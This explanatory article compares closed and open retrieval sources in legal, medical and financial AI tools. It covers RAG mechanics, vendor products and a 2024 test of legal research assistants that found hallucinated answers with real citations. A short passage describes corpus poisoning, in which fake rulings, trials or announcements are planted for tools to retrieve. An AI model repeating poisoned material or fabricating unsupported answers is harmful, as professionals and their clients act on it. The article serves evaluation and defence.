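# Closed and open retrieval sources in AI tools for law, medicine and finance

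## What does it mean for an AI tool's sources to be closed or open?

Many AI tools for lawyers, doctors and financial analysts look up documents before they answer a question. The set of documents or data that a tool can search is its retrieval corpus. A closed corpus is one whose contents an organisation selects and controls, such as a legal publisher's database or a set of licensed medical journals. An open corpus is made up of sources that nobody has vetted for the tool. In practice this means the public web, which the tool reaches through a search engine. Some tools use only one kind of corpus, and many now use both. The choice affects safety because professionals act on the answers, and each kind makes some errors more likely and others less likely.

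Suppose that in December 2026 an American lawyer asks such a tool whether courts must still follow *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the 1935 decision in which the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal by the president without cause. The right answer is no, with a small qualification. On 29 June 2026, the Court struck down that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled whatever else remained of the old decision, except its observation that an agency with no executive power at all may fall outside the president's power of removal.

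A day earlier the right answer was "yes". The Court had for years refused to extend the 1935 decision to new situations, but lower courts still had to follow it. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, described how the federal appeals court in Washington treated the decision as binding when members of other agencies sued over their dismissals. The briefing was correct when it was written, and a search engine can still find it.

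### From the question to the answer

A language model on its own answers from whatever it absorbed in training. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an evaluation of AI legal research tools, uses the term "closed-book" for this. A model whose training ended before the summer of 2026 learned from text in which *Humphrey's Executor* was still binding, so it will probably produce the old answer. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) makes the task "open-book": software fetches documents first, and the model then writes an answer from them. (The word "closed" is a trap here. A tool that searches a closed legal database works open-book.)

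In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a RAG system on the pattern now common in industry, which illustrates how a tool handles the lawyer's question. Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts each document into passages, and an embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When the question arrives, the system converts it too and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest. A second model, the reranker, reorders these passages by comparing them with the question, and only the top passages go to the model that writes the answer. In a legal tool, the answer then includes citations so that the lawyer can open the opinion and check.

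On the open web, a search engine does the storing and matching. *Web search tool*, Anthropic's guide for developers, describes the process. The model first decides whether the question needs a search. If it does, the model writes a query, the system runs it, and the model receives results with each page's title, address and date of last update. The model can use these results to search again. It then writes an answer with citations that each include up to 150 characters of the cited page.

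The model's first step, deciding whether to search, is easy to overlook. Anthropic expects the model to skip the search when a request rests on established facts, and a precedent from 1935 can look like an established fact. OpenAI's *Web search* describes a setting that lets developers make the search compulsory. OpenAI also lets developers see every page the model consulted, and there are often more of these than the answer cites.

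### A scale from closed to open

Most real tools sit somewhere between a sealed collection and the whole web.

A fixed archive is about as closed as a corpus can be. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) describes one that belongs to an Icelandic information service on the European Union. It holds 742 answers that experts wrote and editors approved between 2011 and 2013. Nobody has updated it since, so readers will find nothing about later years, though they can rely on the editing.

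A licensed database is closed too, but its publisher keeps adding to it and may also record what has happened to each document. Legal publishers do this with a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions treat earlier ones. Thomson Reuters explains in *About KeyCite Status Flags* that a red flag in its citator means a case is no longer good law on at least one point. An "overruling risk" icon marks a case that relies on an overruled one, even if the overruling court never mentioned the marked case. The lawyer wants this information about *Humphrey's Executor*, and the text of the 1935 opinion cannot contain it. These marks help an AI tool only if the tool passes them to the model along with the passage.

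Web search with an allow-list is further along the scale. The tool can search only the web domains on the list. OpenAI accepts up to 100 domains, and its example for a medical question lists PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, the World Health Organization and two US health agencies, the CDC and the FDA. Google Cloud's limit is 20, according to *Google Search tool*. Anthropic also accepts a path within a site, so a developer can allow only one section of it. The developer chooses the sites, but their publishers can add pages without anyone checking them for the tool.

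An allow-list strictly limits which sites a tool can use, but a developer can instead ask the model to prefer certain sites. In the web-search mode that Einarsson and colleagues set up, the model's instructions listed trusted domains and asked the model to prefer them, but the software did not enforce the list. The corpus is still open in this case because the model can reach any page on the web, though the instruction may change which pages it picks.

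At the most open end of the scale, the tool searches the whole web live. OpenAI also offers a variant that uses only pages already in its cache or index. This variant shows that the scale mixes who selected the material with how quickly the material changes. A cached copy of the web is as unvetted as the live web but can be out of date. A licensed database with daily additions is far more closed, but it could well be more current than the cache.

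Connectors complicate the picture further. A connector is a software link through which a model queries an outside database, often using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which OpenAI, in *Building MCP servers for plugins and API integrations*, describes as an open protocol on its way to becoming the industry standard. The mechanics are simple. The outside server supplies a list of the functions it offers, the model generates a request to one of them, and the server's reply joins the text from which the model writes its answer. A connector therefore has no place of its own on the scale, and is as closed or as open as whatever stands at the other end. A licensed market-data service and a stranger's home-made server plug in the same way, and OpenAI warns developers that it has not verified remote MCP servers. (OpenAI itself keeps the word "connector" for a small set of built-in links to services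 such as Gmail and Dropbox, which it is phasing out in favour of MCP servers.)

### Where errors enter

Even if the tool runs a search, its answer to the lawyer's question can go wrong in five places. The choice of corpus strongly affects three of them.

| Fault | What it looks like in the example | Does the choice of corpus matter? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The right document is absent | The collection ends in 2025 and has no copy of *Trump v. Slaughter* | Yes |
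| The search misses it | The collection holds the new opinion, but older cases and commentary fill the top places | Somewhat |
| The document is out of date | The top passage comes from a briefing that calls the 1935 decision binding | Yes |
| The document is false | A web page reports a ruling that no court made | Yes |
| The model misreads it | The model receives the new opinion and writes that it settles the position of the Federal Reserve, which the Court left open | Very little |

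A missed document is mostly a fault of the search software. In an example from Leung and colleagues' set of test court judgments, the system found the passage with one defendant's eight-year sentence, but the reranker placed it too low to reach the model, and the answer named the wrong defendant as having the longer sentence. The corpus also plays some part, because the right passage competes with the others in it. Leung and colleagues note that too many passages on one topic can push loosely related text to the top, and the web holds decades of pages that treat *Humphrey's Executor* as binding. In law, as *Hallucination-Free?* points out, two passages from different jurisdictions or decades can use almost the same words but state different rules, and a search that matches meaning alone will not separate them.

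An AI tool can misread a source even after its search has found the right document. The opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* sets out the losing side's argument from *Humphrey's Executor* before rejecting it, and a passage taken from that part could easily look like support for the old rule. Choosing better documents can't prevent this, because the passage comes from the Supreme Court's own opinion.

The error list that Leung and colleagues compiled makes the same point more broadly. It has sixteen types, spread over the cutting of documents into passages, the search, the reranking and the writing. They deliberately left out faults in the corpus and attacks on it. Every one of the sixteen can therefore occur in a collection that contains only sound documents, which puts a limit on how much safety an organisation can gain by closing the corpus. (Some of them do get worse in a large or lopsided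 collection, so the two matters are not fully separate.)

People often lump two of the resulting errors together as "hallucination". A fabrication is a source, quotation or fact that does not exist. In an example from Leung and colleagues, a model asked for a patient's history from test hospital records wrote that the patient had Parkinson's disease, when the records described someone who had been generally healthy. A misgrounded answer cites a real source that does not support the claim. *Hallucination-Free?* gives the example of a correct statement, that the U.S. Constitution protects same-sex marriage, followed by a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The paper argues that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases. A lawyer who looks up an invented case finds nothing, but one who looks up *Miranda* has to read the decision to notice the problem.

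The word "grounded" is also ambiguous. In computer science, an answer is grounded if it is faithful to the documents the model received, whatever their quality. An answer that repeats a 2025 briefing on *Humphrey's Executor* passes that test but is wrong. *Hallucination-Free?* uses a stricter test that also requires the cited source to govern the question.

### Coverage, freshness and poisoning

Coverage is the share of users' questions that the corpus contains enough material to answer. The same database can have high coverage for one lawyer and low coverage for another. A collection of federal court decisions serves a lawyer in a federal case well but may be useless for a dispute over a town's building rules. A library of clinical trials may have nothing on a disease so rare that it appears only in reports of single patients. An analyst will find little about a privately owned supplier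 in a database of listed companies' filings. The open web has better coverage almost by definition, though its material on the rare disease may come from a patient forum.

When the corpus falls short, the safe response is for the tool to abstain by reporting that it cannot answer from its sources. Models do not always do this. In a finance example from Leung and colleagues, a user asks how much a company raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The retrieved passages cover 2018 but contain nothing on fundraising, and the model answers that the company raised no money that month, although the passages don't establish this. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a paper on the design of trustworthy AI systems, traces fabricated answers to this combination of a coverage gap and a failure to abstain. Low coverage is therefore mainly a nuisance unless the tool abstains unreliably, in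 which case it is a safety problem.

Freshness is how closely the corpus matches current law, evidence or figures. In the legal example, a collection became out of date on this point in a single day, although none of its documents changed. In medicine, a regulator may add a warning to a drug's label while last year's dosing guide still recommends the old dose. In finance, a company may correct its reported profit for a past year while an analyst's database still shows the original figure. Live web search helps because it can find the new opinion, label or accounts soon after publication, but it also finds the old pages, most of which stay online. The update date that a search tool returns with each page is weak evidence that the content is current, because a site can update a page and leave a superseded rule on it.

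Corpus poisoning means placing false or manipulative material where a tool will retrieve it. Someone could post an invented court decision formatted like a real one, a supplement seller could publish a trial that never took place, and a fraudster could issue a fake merger announcement to move a share price. This is easy to do on the web. Einarsson and colleagues recount the case of a journalist who put a fabricated claim on a personal web page, and within a day mainstream AI assistants were repeating it as fact. A corpus's exposure to poisoning is how easily an outsider can do this to it. Exposure generally rises with openness, because an attacker targeting a closed collection first has to get a document past the people or software that control what goes in.

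## What do legal, medical and financial AI products actually search?

By late 2026 the two largest legal publishers, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, had both added web search alongside their own databases. In medicine, the best-known specialist products still answer from journals and guidelines that a company has licensed or written. In finance, general models can now query licensed data through connectors. Nearly all public information about these designs comes from the companies that sell them, and outsiders have checked very little of it.

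### Westlaw and CoCounsel

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court decisions, statutes and commentary, and Practical Law, a library of practice guides and templates. Its AI assistant, CoCounsel Legal, searches both, along with documents the customer supplies. The latest version, released in the US on 20 August (Thomson Reuters, 2026), uses Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for programs in which a model plans and carries out several steps. Thomson Reuters employs lawyer-editors to maintain and annotate its content. *Redline comparison for AI legal research at small US law firms*, a guide by Ju on the company's site, gives their number as more than 1,200, while the company's *Beyond chatbots* gives it as more than 1,500.

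Ramanathan (2026), head of legal products at Thomson Reuters, wrote in *CoCounsel Legal* in April that the assistant "doesn't reason from the web". In its marketing copy, *You've walked into the right library*, the company says every answer rests on Westlaw, Practical Law and the customer's own knowledge, "never on the open web".

In May 2026, CoCounsel gained a feature called Web Search. Thomson Reuters' *May's CoCounsel Legal Releases* (2026) describes it as a way to find nonlegal background, such as news about a client or an industry. According to Thomson Reuters' July 2026 FAQ for Japanese customers, the feature passes the lawyer's question unaltered to OpenAI's search service, which covers the whole accessible web apart from some blocked topics and sources. Government sites and sites recommended by Thomson Reuters' editors come first in the results. A firm cannot restrict the search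 to those sites, but an administrator can turn the feature off for particular users. Web Search does not search Westlaw or Practical Law, and Thomson Reuters does not verify the results.

Thomson Reuters' support page, *Skill*, also warns that Web Search does not detect when a web page contradicts Westlaw, and that it may still produce an answer when it has found too little to support one.

The two sets of statements are compatible if "CoCounsel" means the research mode in one and the whole product in the other. A busy lawyer could easily miss the difference. Either typing "@web" or including a phrase such as "search online" in the question starts a web search, and in July the planned labels for trusted sites were not yet available. If the lawyer then asks for a draft based on the results, CoCounsel works from the text in the chat and cannot reopen the web pages, so a mistake in the summary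 will probably pass into the draft. The August announcement does not mention Web Search, so it is unclear how much of this applies to the newest version.

CoCounsel also has an allow-list feature, International Legal Research, which answers questions on French, German and EU law using only approved legal websites (Thomson Reuters, *CoCounsel Legal — June 2026 Releases*, 2026). The announcement does not name the websites. CoCounsel therefore contains three kinds of corpus, and the lawyer's choice of feature determines which one it searches.

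The closed part includes more than court decisions and editors' notes. Deep Research, which writes long research reports, also draws on Reuters news stories, according to Thomson Reuters' *What true deep research looks like*. A copy of the instructions for its connector, on skills.sh's *cocounsel legal:deep research*, also lists JD Supra, which distributes articles that law firms write largely to attract clients. Thomson Reuters chose to include the feed, but that doesn't mean an editor vets each article.

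CoCounsel links to its sources so that users can check its answers. Ramanathan also describes a "citation ledger" that records every source the software opens and the passages it reads. Another feature, Deep Research Verify, compares each claim with the authority cited for it and flags apparent mismatches. It is meant to catch misgrounded answers, though Thomson Reuters does not say in its announcements how many it catches.

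### Lexis+ with Protégé

LexisNexis users choose between two modes. According to LexisNexis' *Lexis+ with Protégé*, Legal AI grounds its responses in the company's own cases, statutes and commentary. General AI offers models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for tasks such as client emails and brainstorming, and it can search the web. In the December 2025 version, LexisNexis (2025) let General AI users select any combination of LexisNexis content, web pages and their own documents. Separate software agents search each source, and the results are combined into a single answer with the sources labeled.

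The two modes also differ in how they check citations. According to LexisNexis' *General AI in Lexis+ with Protégé*, an agent checks each legal citation in a General AI answer against the company's database to see whether the source exists. The company lists the full service of its citator, Shepard's, as part of Legal AI. Checking only that a source exists would not help the lawyer asking about *Humphrey's Executor*, which is a real decision that has been overruled.

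LexisNexis also states that not all General AI responses rest on its content, and that its Deep Research feature works only when the user has selected web sources. Lexis's most elaborate research mode therefore requires its least vetted material. Ju, a competitor, emphasizes this restriction in the comparison for small firms, but LexisNexis states it in its own FAQ. The restriction may not last. Legaltech News' *Lexis Expands Agentic AI Capabilities for Lexis+ With Protégé* (2026) reports an August upgrade that connects the product to clients' data repositories, and plans for a model of the company's own.

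LexisNexis says its collection contains 200 billion documents and grows by four million each day. Neither publisher explains in these materials how its search ranks passages or how often it misses a document in the database.

### Letting other companies' models in

Thomson Reuters lets subscribers use CoCounsel Legal from inside Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and plans a similar link to Amazon's assistant. LexisNexis has been warier of such connectors. *What We Learned from Evaluating MCP-Based Workflows for Authoritative Legal AI*, by its chief technology officer, Dickason (2026), describes side-by-side tests of a general model alone, the same kind of model with a LexisNexis connector, and Lexis+ with Protégé. A connector fails the company's test if the model adds statutes, citations or interpretations that LexisNexis did not supply, or if a reader could reasonably think that the whole answer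 came from LexisNexis. The company also wants the same question to get much the same answer each time.

This is a problem with connectors. If a database returns five cases and the model adds a sixth from memory, the reader sees one answer with a trusted publisher's name attached. Dickason insists that the caution is "not a competitive posture", but it does suit the company. Two months earlier, in *The Power of Agentic AI for Legal Work*, Dickason and Bleich (2026), who is Anthropic's general counsel, had argued for bringing outside models into the LexisNexis platform rather than linking tools across platforms. The General AI mode also mixes LexisNexis material with web pages and the model's own text, and the company relies on labels to tell them apart.

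### Building on public case law

American court opinions carry no copyright, so a newcomer can build a legal database without a publisher's permission, as the startup Midpage did. LawNext's *Legal Research Startup Midpage Passes Threshold as It Achieves Full Case Coverage* (2025) reports that Midpage started with public data, including a free archive called CourtListener, and spent two years filling gaps until it had more than 10 million cases. It then still lacked state trial courts and federal criminal cases at trial level. Midpage's later *Release*, which announced a ChatGPT connector, lists coverage of all federal and state appellate courts, federal district court opinions and several specialised tribunals, with daily updates.

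Midpage had to build its own citator too, and used AI to do so. Its founder, Otto Zastrow, told LawNext that the citator was about as accurate as those of LexisNexis and Westlaw, and that Vanderbilt Law School would test this independently. Without outside approval, he said, "how is anybody supposed to know if it's good enough"?

Midpage's database is closed, but many customers reach it through open tools such as Claude. Within about a month of the launch of Midpage's Claude connector, roughly a third of its users were doing research through it. Claude and ChatGPT search the web by default, which Midpage advertises as an advantage because a lawyer can get a company's filing from a government website and case law from Midpage in one conversation. A given sentence in the answer may then rest on a checked opinion or on a web page, depending on how the model uses the two sources.

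AI tools can now connect to CourtListener, an archive of millions of court decisions and a large set of federal court filings. Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs it, launched a connector for Claude in May 2026, on the same day as a Thomson Reuters integration (LawNext, *Two Legal Research Providers Launch MCP Integrations with Claude*, 2026). In August, it announced one for Google's legal product (Free Law Project, *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise*, 2026). The CourtListener tool can verify citations, but its citator is still under construction, and the project is still scanning older American case law to complete the archive (O'Diah, *AI Tools and Assistants such as Claude Can Now Connect to CourtListener*, 2026).

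More products probably use these public sources than their customers realise. LLRX (2023), a legal research site, noted that most of the newer products it discussed did not disclose exactly where they got their case law, and its contributor suspected that many were using CourtListener. If that is still true, two tools that give a lawyer the same answer may both be missing the same cases.

### Medicine

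OpenEvidence is free to verified US health professionals and funded by advertising. The company reports that more than 40% of American physicians use it daily, but Paragi (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, an assessment for clinicians in Louisiana, found no published method behind that figure.

OpenEvidence's main asset is a set of licences. Paragi's list includes the full text of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) back to 1990, *JAMA* and its specialty journals, and the cancer treatment guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN). Cochrane announced that a deal with the publisher Wiley added the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, which pools the results of trials on a question. The deal also added more than 400 journals and books, according to Research Information's *Wiley content to power OpenEvidence clinical AI platform*. Wiley promises to pass on new content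 within a day of publication, R&D World reports. The cancer centre Memorial Sloan Kettering is contributing its precision oncology knowledge base to a specialised cancer agent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*.

The total size of OpenEvidence's collection is less clear. Paragi reports 35 million licensed publications. UBC Wiki, a guide for librarians, gives the same number but attributes it to PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical literature. PubMed mostly holds abstracts, so if the 35 million are largely PubMed entries, OpenEvidence probably has the full text of only a fraction of them. A doctor therefore cannot assume that the software had access to the methods section of a paper it cites.

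OpenEvidence also searches material that is not published literature. According to Paragi, when the tool finds no answer in journals, it queries a repository from Atropos Health, which holds more than 10 million observational studies generated from health records and insurance claims. These studies may be the only evidence available on an unusual patient, but they have not been through the journal peer review that the phrase "licensed journals" might lead a reader to expect.

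OpenEvidence says that it does not rely on the open internet. Knowledgespeak, a publishing news service, describes the company's "gold in, gold out" principle as training models on peer-reviewed literature. Training is separate from retrieval, though. In its account of the Wiley deal, R&D World describes a retrieval system that shows doctors a quotation, chart or snippet with a live link to the original, which they can open in full if they have access.

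The company also describes a central model that routes each question to one of more than 160 subspecialty models, and a search that follows links between diseases, drugs and biological pathways. Paragi found no independent audit of this design. OpenEvidence does not publish how often its search finds the right paper, or explain how it splits up documents as different as a trial report and a branching treatment guideline.

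UpToDate Expert AI, from the publisher Wolters Kluwer, has a much narrower corpus. It answers from UpToDate, a clinical reference work that physicians write and edit for the company. Doctors therefore get a summary of advice that a named expert has already weighed, rather than a new synthesis of studies. The tool has no source for questions on topics that UpToDate doesn't cover.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make general-purpose AI assistants, both launched healthcare versions in January 2026. Anthropic's version uses connectors to public resources such as PubMed and Medicare's coverage rules, while OpenAI's gives answers that cite studies and guidelines. When a product uses connectors, what it searches depends largely on which ones the hospital turns on.

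### Finance

Financial analysts often look up numbers rather than text. Bloomberg and FactSet sell price data, forecasts and company accounts, which their staff standardise so that figures from different companies can be compared. Bloomberg's AI features, such as summaries of earnings calls, are part of the Terminal, its subscription service. AlphaSense sells AI search over documents, including company filings, earnings call transcripts, brokers' research and interviews with industry experts. LexisNexis' *Nexis+ with Protégé Business Intelligence Platform* covers filings, analyst reports, earnings calls and news.

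"Curated" means something different for broker research than for a medical journal. A broker's report is in the collection because the bank agreed to supply it, and nobody at the data company has vouched for its forecast. Banks also decide which customers may read their research, so two analysts who ask the same product the same question may be searching different collections.

Connectors suit this kind of data well. Anthropic's offering for financial firms, launched in July 2025, links Claude to providers including FactSet and S&P Global. The model can retrieve a specific item, such as one company's revenue for one quarter, rather than searching for a passage that may only resemble the right one. It can still retrieve the wrong figure if it confuses a fiscal year with a calendar year or adjusted profit with reported profit.

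The original documents are often public. Listed companies in the US file their accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which posts them online for free. Tax tools also rely on public documents. Thomson Reuters says CoCounsel Tax draws on its own expert guidance, the Internal Revenue Code and government sources, "not on the open web". Anyone can read the code online, so customers are paying for the selection and commentary.

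| Product | What it searches | Who selects the content | Can it reach the open web? | How a user can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoCounsel Legal | Westlaw, Practical Law, the customer's documents | Thomson Reuters' editors | Yes, through Web Search, as of July 2026 | Linked citations; Deep Research Verify |
| Lexis+ with Protégé | LexisNexis content, the customer's documents | LexisNexis | Yes, in General AI mode | Labelled sources; Shepard's |
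| Midpage | US case law, built up from public data | Midpage | Through ChatGPT or Claude when used as a connector | Linked opinions; its own citator |
| CourtListener connector | Court decisions and federal filings | Free Law Project | Through the assistant it is connected to | Free public archive; citator unfinished in May 2026 |
| OpenEvidence | Licensed journals and guidelines, a wider literature index, Atropos studies | OpenEvidence and its partners | No, according to the company | Snippets and live links |
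| UpToDate Expert AI | UpToDate's own articles | Wolters Kluwer's physician editors | No | The underlying UpToDate articles |
| FactSet data in Claude | Standardised financial data | FactSet | Through Claude's own search | Comparison with FactSet, for subscribers |

### Why vendors keep collections closed

Vendors usually say they search closed collections because they are more reliable. Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product, told TechTarget that the company's agents search a "curated, annotated, corrected collection of law" and that this is "not remotely like searching the open web". The argument is somewhat persuasive, since a general search engine has no citator to show whether a case is still good law.

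Copyright also affects what these products can search, and its effect varies by field. Court opinions are free to copy, but headnotes, practice guides and most journal articles are not. A web search tool can reach only the part of a paywalled article that the publisher shows to everyone, as Thomson Reuters acknowledges of its own Web Search. To get the full text, a company has to sign a contract that limits what it can do with the content. Paragi suggests that publishers find it easier to deal with OpenEvidence than with the big AI laboratories, because OpenEvidence uses their articles for retrieval, not to train a competing general model.

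Commercial advantage is another factor, and vendors are quite open about it when addressing buyers. Thomson Reuters argues in *Beyond chatbots* that as basic AI becomes a commodity, whatever distinguishes professional tools will matter more. It quotes its chief executive, Steve Hasker, as saying of the company's expert-trained agents, "that is why we are going to win". LexisNexis claimed a foundation "that no competitor can match" in a February 2026 launch announcement, carried in LawFuel's *LexisNexis Unveils Lexis+ with Protégé* (2026). The testing company Vals AI, in its study of legal research tools, *VLAIR* (2025), called access to proprietary databases perhaps the last remaining "moat" in legal AI.

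Access to content protects some products from competitors better than others. On 9 April 2026 Paragi said no competitor could quickly replicate OpenEvidence's relationships with NEJM, JAMA and the NCCN. Six days later Abridge (2026), which makes software that turns conversations with patients into clinical notes, announced content partnerships with the publishers of NEJM and JAMA. Those publishers evidently prefer to sell to several customers. A legal publisher that owns its commentary has no such reason to share it with a rival.

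### What secrecy costs outside evaluators

When a tool gives a wrong answer, an evaluator wants to know whether a document was missing or misread, because the two errors need different fixes. Anyone can check whether a case is in CourtListener's archive. Checking a subscription database requires an account, and even then the evaluator sees only the documents the tool cited.

OpenEvidence requires a US clinician's identification number to open an account. This excludes medical librarians, whose job includes assessing information sources. Michelle Kraft, a medical librarian quoted by UBC Wiki, could not judge its sources or the precision of its search, and so could not say whether to recommend it.

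Vals AI evaluates a legal AI product only with the vendor's explicit approval and lets vendors withdraw before publication. Some vendors that signed up for legal research in its first study dropped out when Vals moved that topic to a separate report. The October 2025 report covered Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT, but not Westlaw or Lexis. The results probably make legal AI products as a group look better than they are, since vendors that expect to do poorly have a reason not to take part.

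Closed sources also complicated the scoring. To keep the graders from recognising the products, Vals removed links to proprietary sources but kept links to public ones. Graders could open the public sources, but had to rely on the reference answers and their own research for the proprietary ones. Vals found a faulty question after the vendors had cut off access, so it could not rerun the question and had to discard it.

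### Advertising and licensing

OpenEvidence, which carries advertising, is the clearest case in which someone other than the user pays. UpToDate sells no advertising, according to EMARKETER's *Openevidence Trends & Statistics*. OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, told MedCity News (2026) that its ads appear for the few seconds while the software gathers evidence and disappear when the answer arrives. The company's advertising policy (OpenEvidence, 2024) states that the ad and answer systems are "fully unconnected" and that advertisers can never influence the content.

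That promise is about whether ads influence answers. It doesn't rule out the reverse, and MedCity News reports that the privacy policy allows the company to record which topics a clinician engages with and tailor ads accordingly. There is no evidence that an advertiser has ever changed an answer, but outsiders can't confirm that the promise is kept. An evaluator would need access to OpenEvidence's index and ad records to compare how often the search retrieves papers on advertised drugs and on their unadvertised rivals, after allowing for the strength of the evidence on each. Paragi worries that even without any link between the ad and answer systems, a doctor who has just seen an ad for a diabetes drug may be influenced by it in the next consultation.

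Licences could unintentionally affect which sources a tool retrieves. A journal that supplies full text gives the search dozens of passages that might match a question, while a journal that supplies only abstracts gives it one or two. Licensed journals should therefore turn up more often than their share of good research justifies, unless the ranking corrects for this. OpenEvidence has not published how its ranking works. The same reasoning applies to a legal publisher whose tool searches its own practice guides but not a competitor's.

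Drug companies have an interest in which papers a tool like OpenEvidence retrieves. In 2026 James Phimister, an OpenEvidence adviser, gave a keynote to the International Society for Medical Publication Professionals on how information reaches the point of care, according to Open Pharma's *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual*. Many of the society's members help to plan and write up company-sponsored studies. They could serve the companies' interest by steering those studies towards journals that OpenEvidence licenses, without any contact with its advertising side.

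## Does a closed legal database stop an AI tool from misstating the law?

A closed legal database helps, but it does not stop an AI tool from misstating the law. Tools that look up the law before answering make fewer errors than models that answer from memory. But researchers who test tools built on closed legal databases keep finding misstatements, often with a link to a real case. It is harder to say how much of the benefit comes from closing the database rather than from searching at all, because only one of the main studies compared closed-database tools with one that searched the web, and that study included neither Westlaw nor Lexis.

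### "Hallucination-free"

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters released their first AI research assistants between October 2023 and January 2024, a few months after a New York lawyer was sanctioned for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The publishers marketed their vetted databases as a way to prevent this. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, a startup that Thomson Reuters bought, said its CoCounsel assistant did not make up facts, because it answered from known, reliable sources or not at all. In February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

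*Hallucination-Free?* collects these statements and points out that the companies used "hallucination" in different ways. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes or regulations. A company press release defined it more broadly, as responses that sound plausible but are completely false. LexisNexis made the narrowest promise, which was only that each link would lead to a real document. A tool could keep that promise by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer, even when the case was irrelevant to the question.

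### The 2024 test

Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and four colleagues at Stanford and Yale wrote the paper to check these claims. They put together 202 questions, of which 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice papers, and 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law. Another 22 had a false premise, such as a request for a case saying that a pedestrian can be guilty of theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels. The last 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers preregistered the questions on 22 March 2024, before running them, so that they could not later pick questions that made the products look bad.

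The researchers then pasted each question by hand into Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, they put the same questions to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, without a search tool.

An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. An accurate answer was correct and properly cited. Refusals counted as incomplete, as did correct answers without citations. Three people with legal training graded every answer by hand. A fourth reviewer, who had only the written instructions, agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

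| Tool | What it searched | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | LexisNexis cases, statutes and commentary | 65% | 18% | About 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Westlaw cases, statutes and editors' notes | 41% | 25% | 1 in 3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | Practice guides by Thomson Reuters' lawyers | 19% | 62% | About 1 in 6 |

Ask Practical Law AI had by far the narrowest corpus, and the company's own lawyers wrote every document in it. It failed to answer most questions completely, which is unsurprising because the collection had no court decisions. But it also gave wrong answers about as often as Lexis+ AI did, so the smaller, more carefully edited collection did not make it safer.

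Westlaw did poorly partly because its answers were longer. They averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and one false statement was enough for an answer to count as wrong.

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but GPT-4 attempted more questions. Among direct answers, those from Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Much of these two products' advantage therefore came from answering less often. Lexis+ AI did better on this measure. GPT-4 had no access to the web, so the test compares a closed database with no database. It does not show how a general model with a search engine would compare with the specialist tools.

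The researchers also compared each wrong answer with the documents that the tool had retrieved. In Lexis+ AI, poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations. In Westlaw it contributed to only 20%, while faulty reasoning contributed to 61%. (These are estimates, because the products list the documents but not the passages that the model received.) So Westlaw's tool often retrieved a relevant case but misread it. In one answer, it stated that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the loan money, and cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*, which held the opposite.

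### Two wrong answers with real citations

In one exchange that the researchers reproduce, the user asks Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool names *Luther v. Locke*, a real decision of a federal court in Virginia from January 2010, and gives its citation number.

The answer also says that the plaintiff was appealing a decision by a Judge Ellis, which hardly fits with its claim that Wilgarten wrote the opinion. A third judge, Leonie Brinkema, actually wrote it. The opinion isn't notable either, since it was never published and only one unrelated case has cited it.

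The researchers attribute the error to a search that matched on similarity. The plaintiff's name was William Luther, and the word "judge" appears nine times in an order of about 900 words, so the order resembled a question about a Judge Luther Wilgarten. Such a search returns the nearest documents it has, however poor the match, and the model treated the nearest one as the answer. Nothing in the database was false, and the link worked, so LexisNexis kept its promise about citations.

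The second example is more dangerous, because a careful lawyer could miss the error. The question was whether police may search a car without a warrant when the driver cannot produce identification. Lexis+ AI answered that a limited search of places where a wallet might be hidden is reasonable. It said that the court had upheld such a search in *Arturo D.*, and it cited *People v. Lopez* in support. But in *Lopez*, the California Supreme Court overturned *Arturo D.* A defence lawyer who trusted the answer might not challenge an unlawful search.

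Checking whether *Lopez* is still good law would not reveal this error, because it is. The tool took a description of the old rule from the case, and a database's warning marks apply to whole cases, not to individual sentences. The same thing happened when the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about abortion. It described the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2022, and cited a case that had not been overturned and had a positive mark from the company's citator.

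Westlaw's citator may have made some errors harder to spot. In several answers, the tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing any case for it. The researchers suspect that the software wrote the text first and then added citations, leaving out any case with a red flag. If so, readers saw the overruled rule without the flagged citation that could have warned them.

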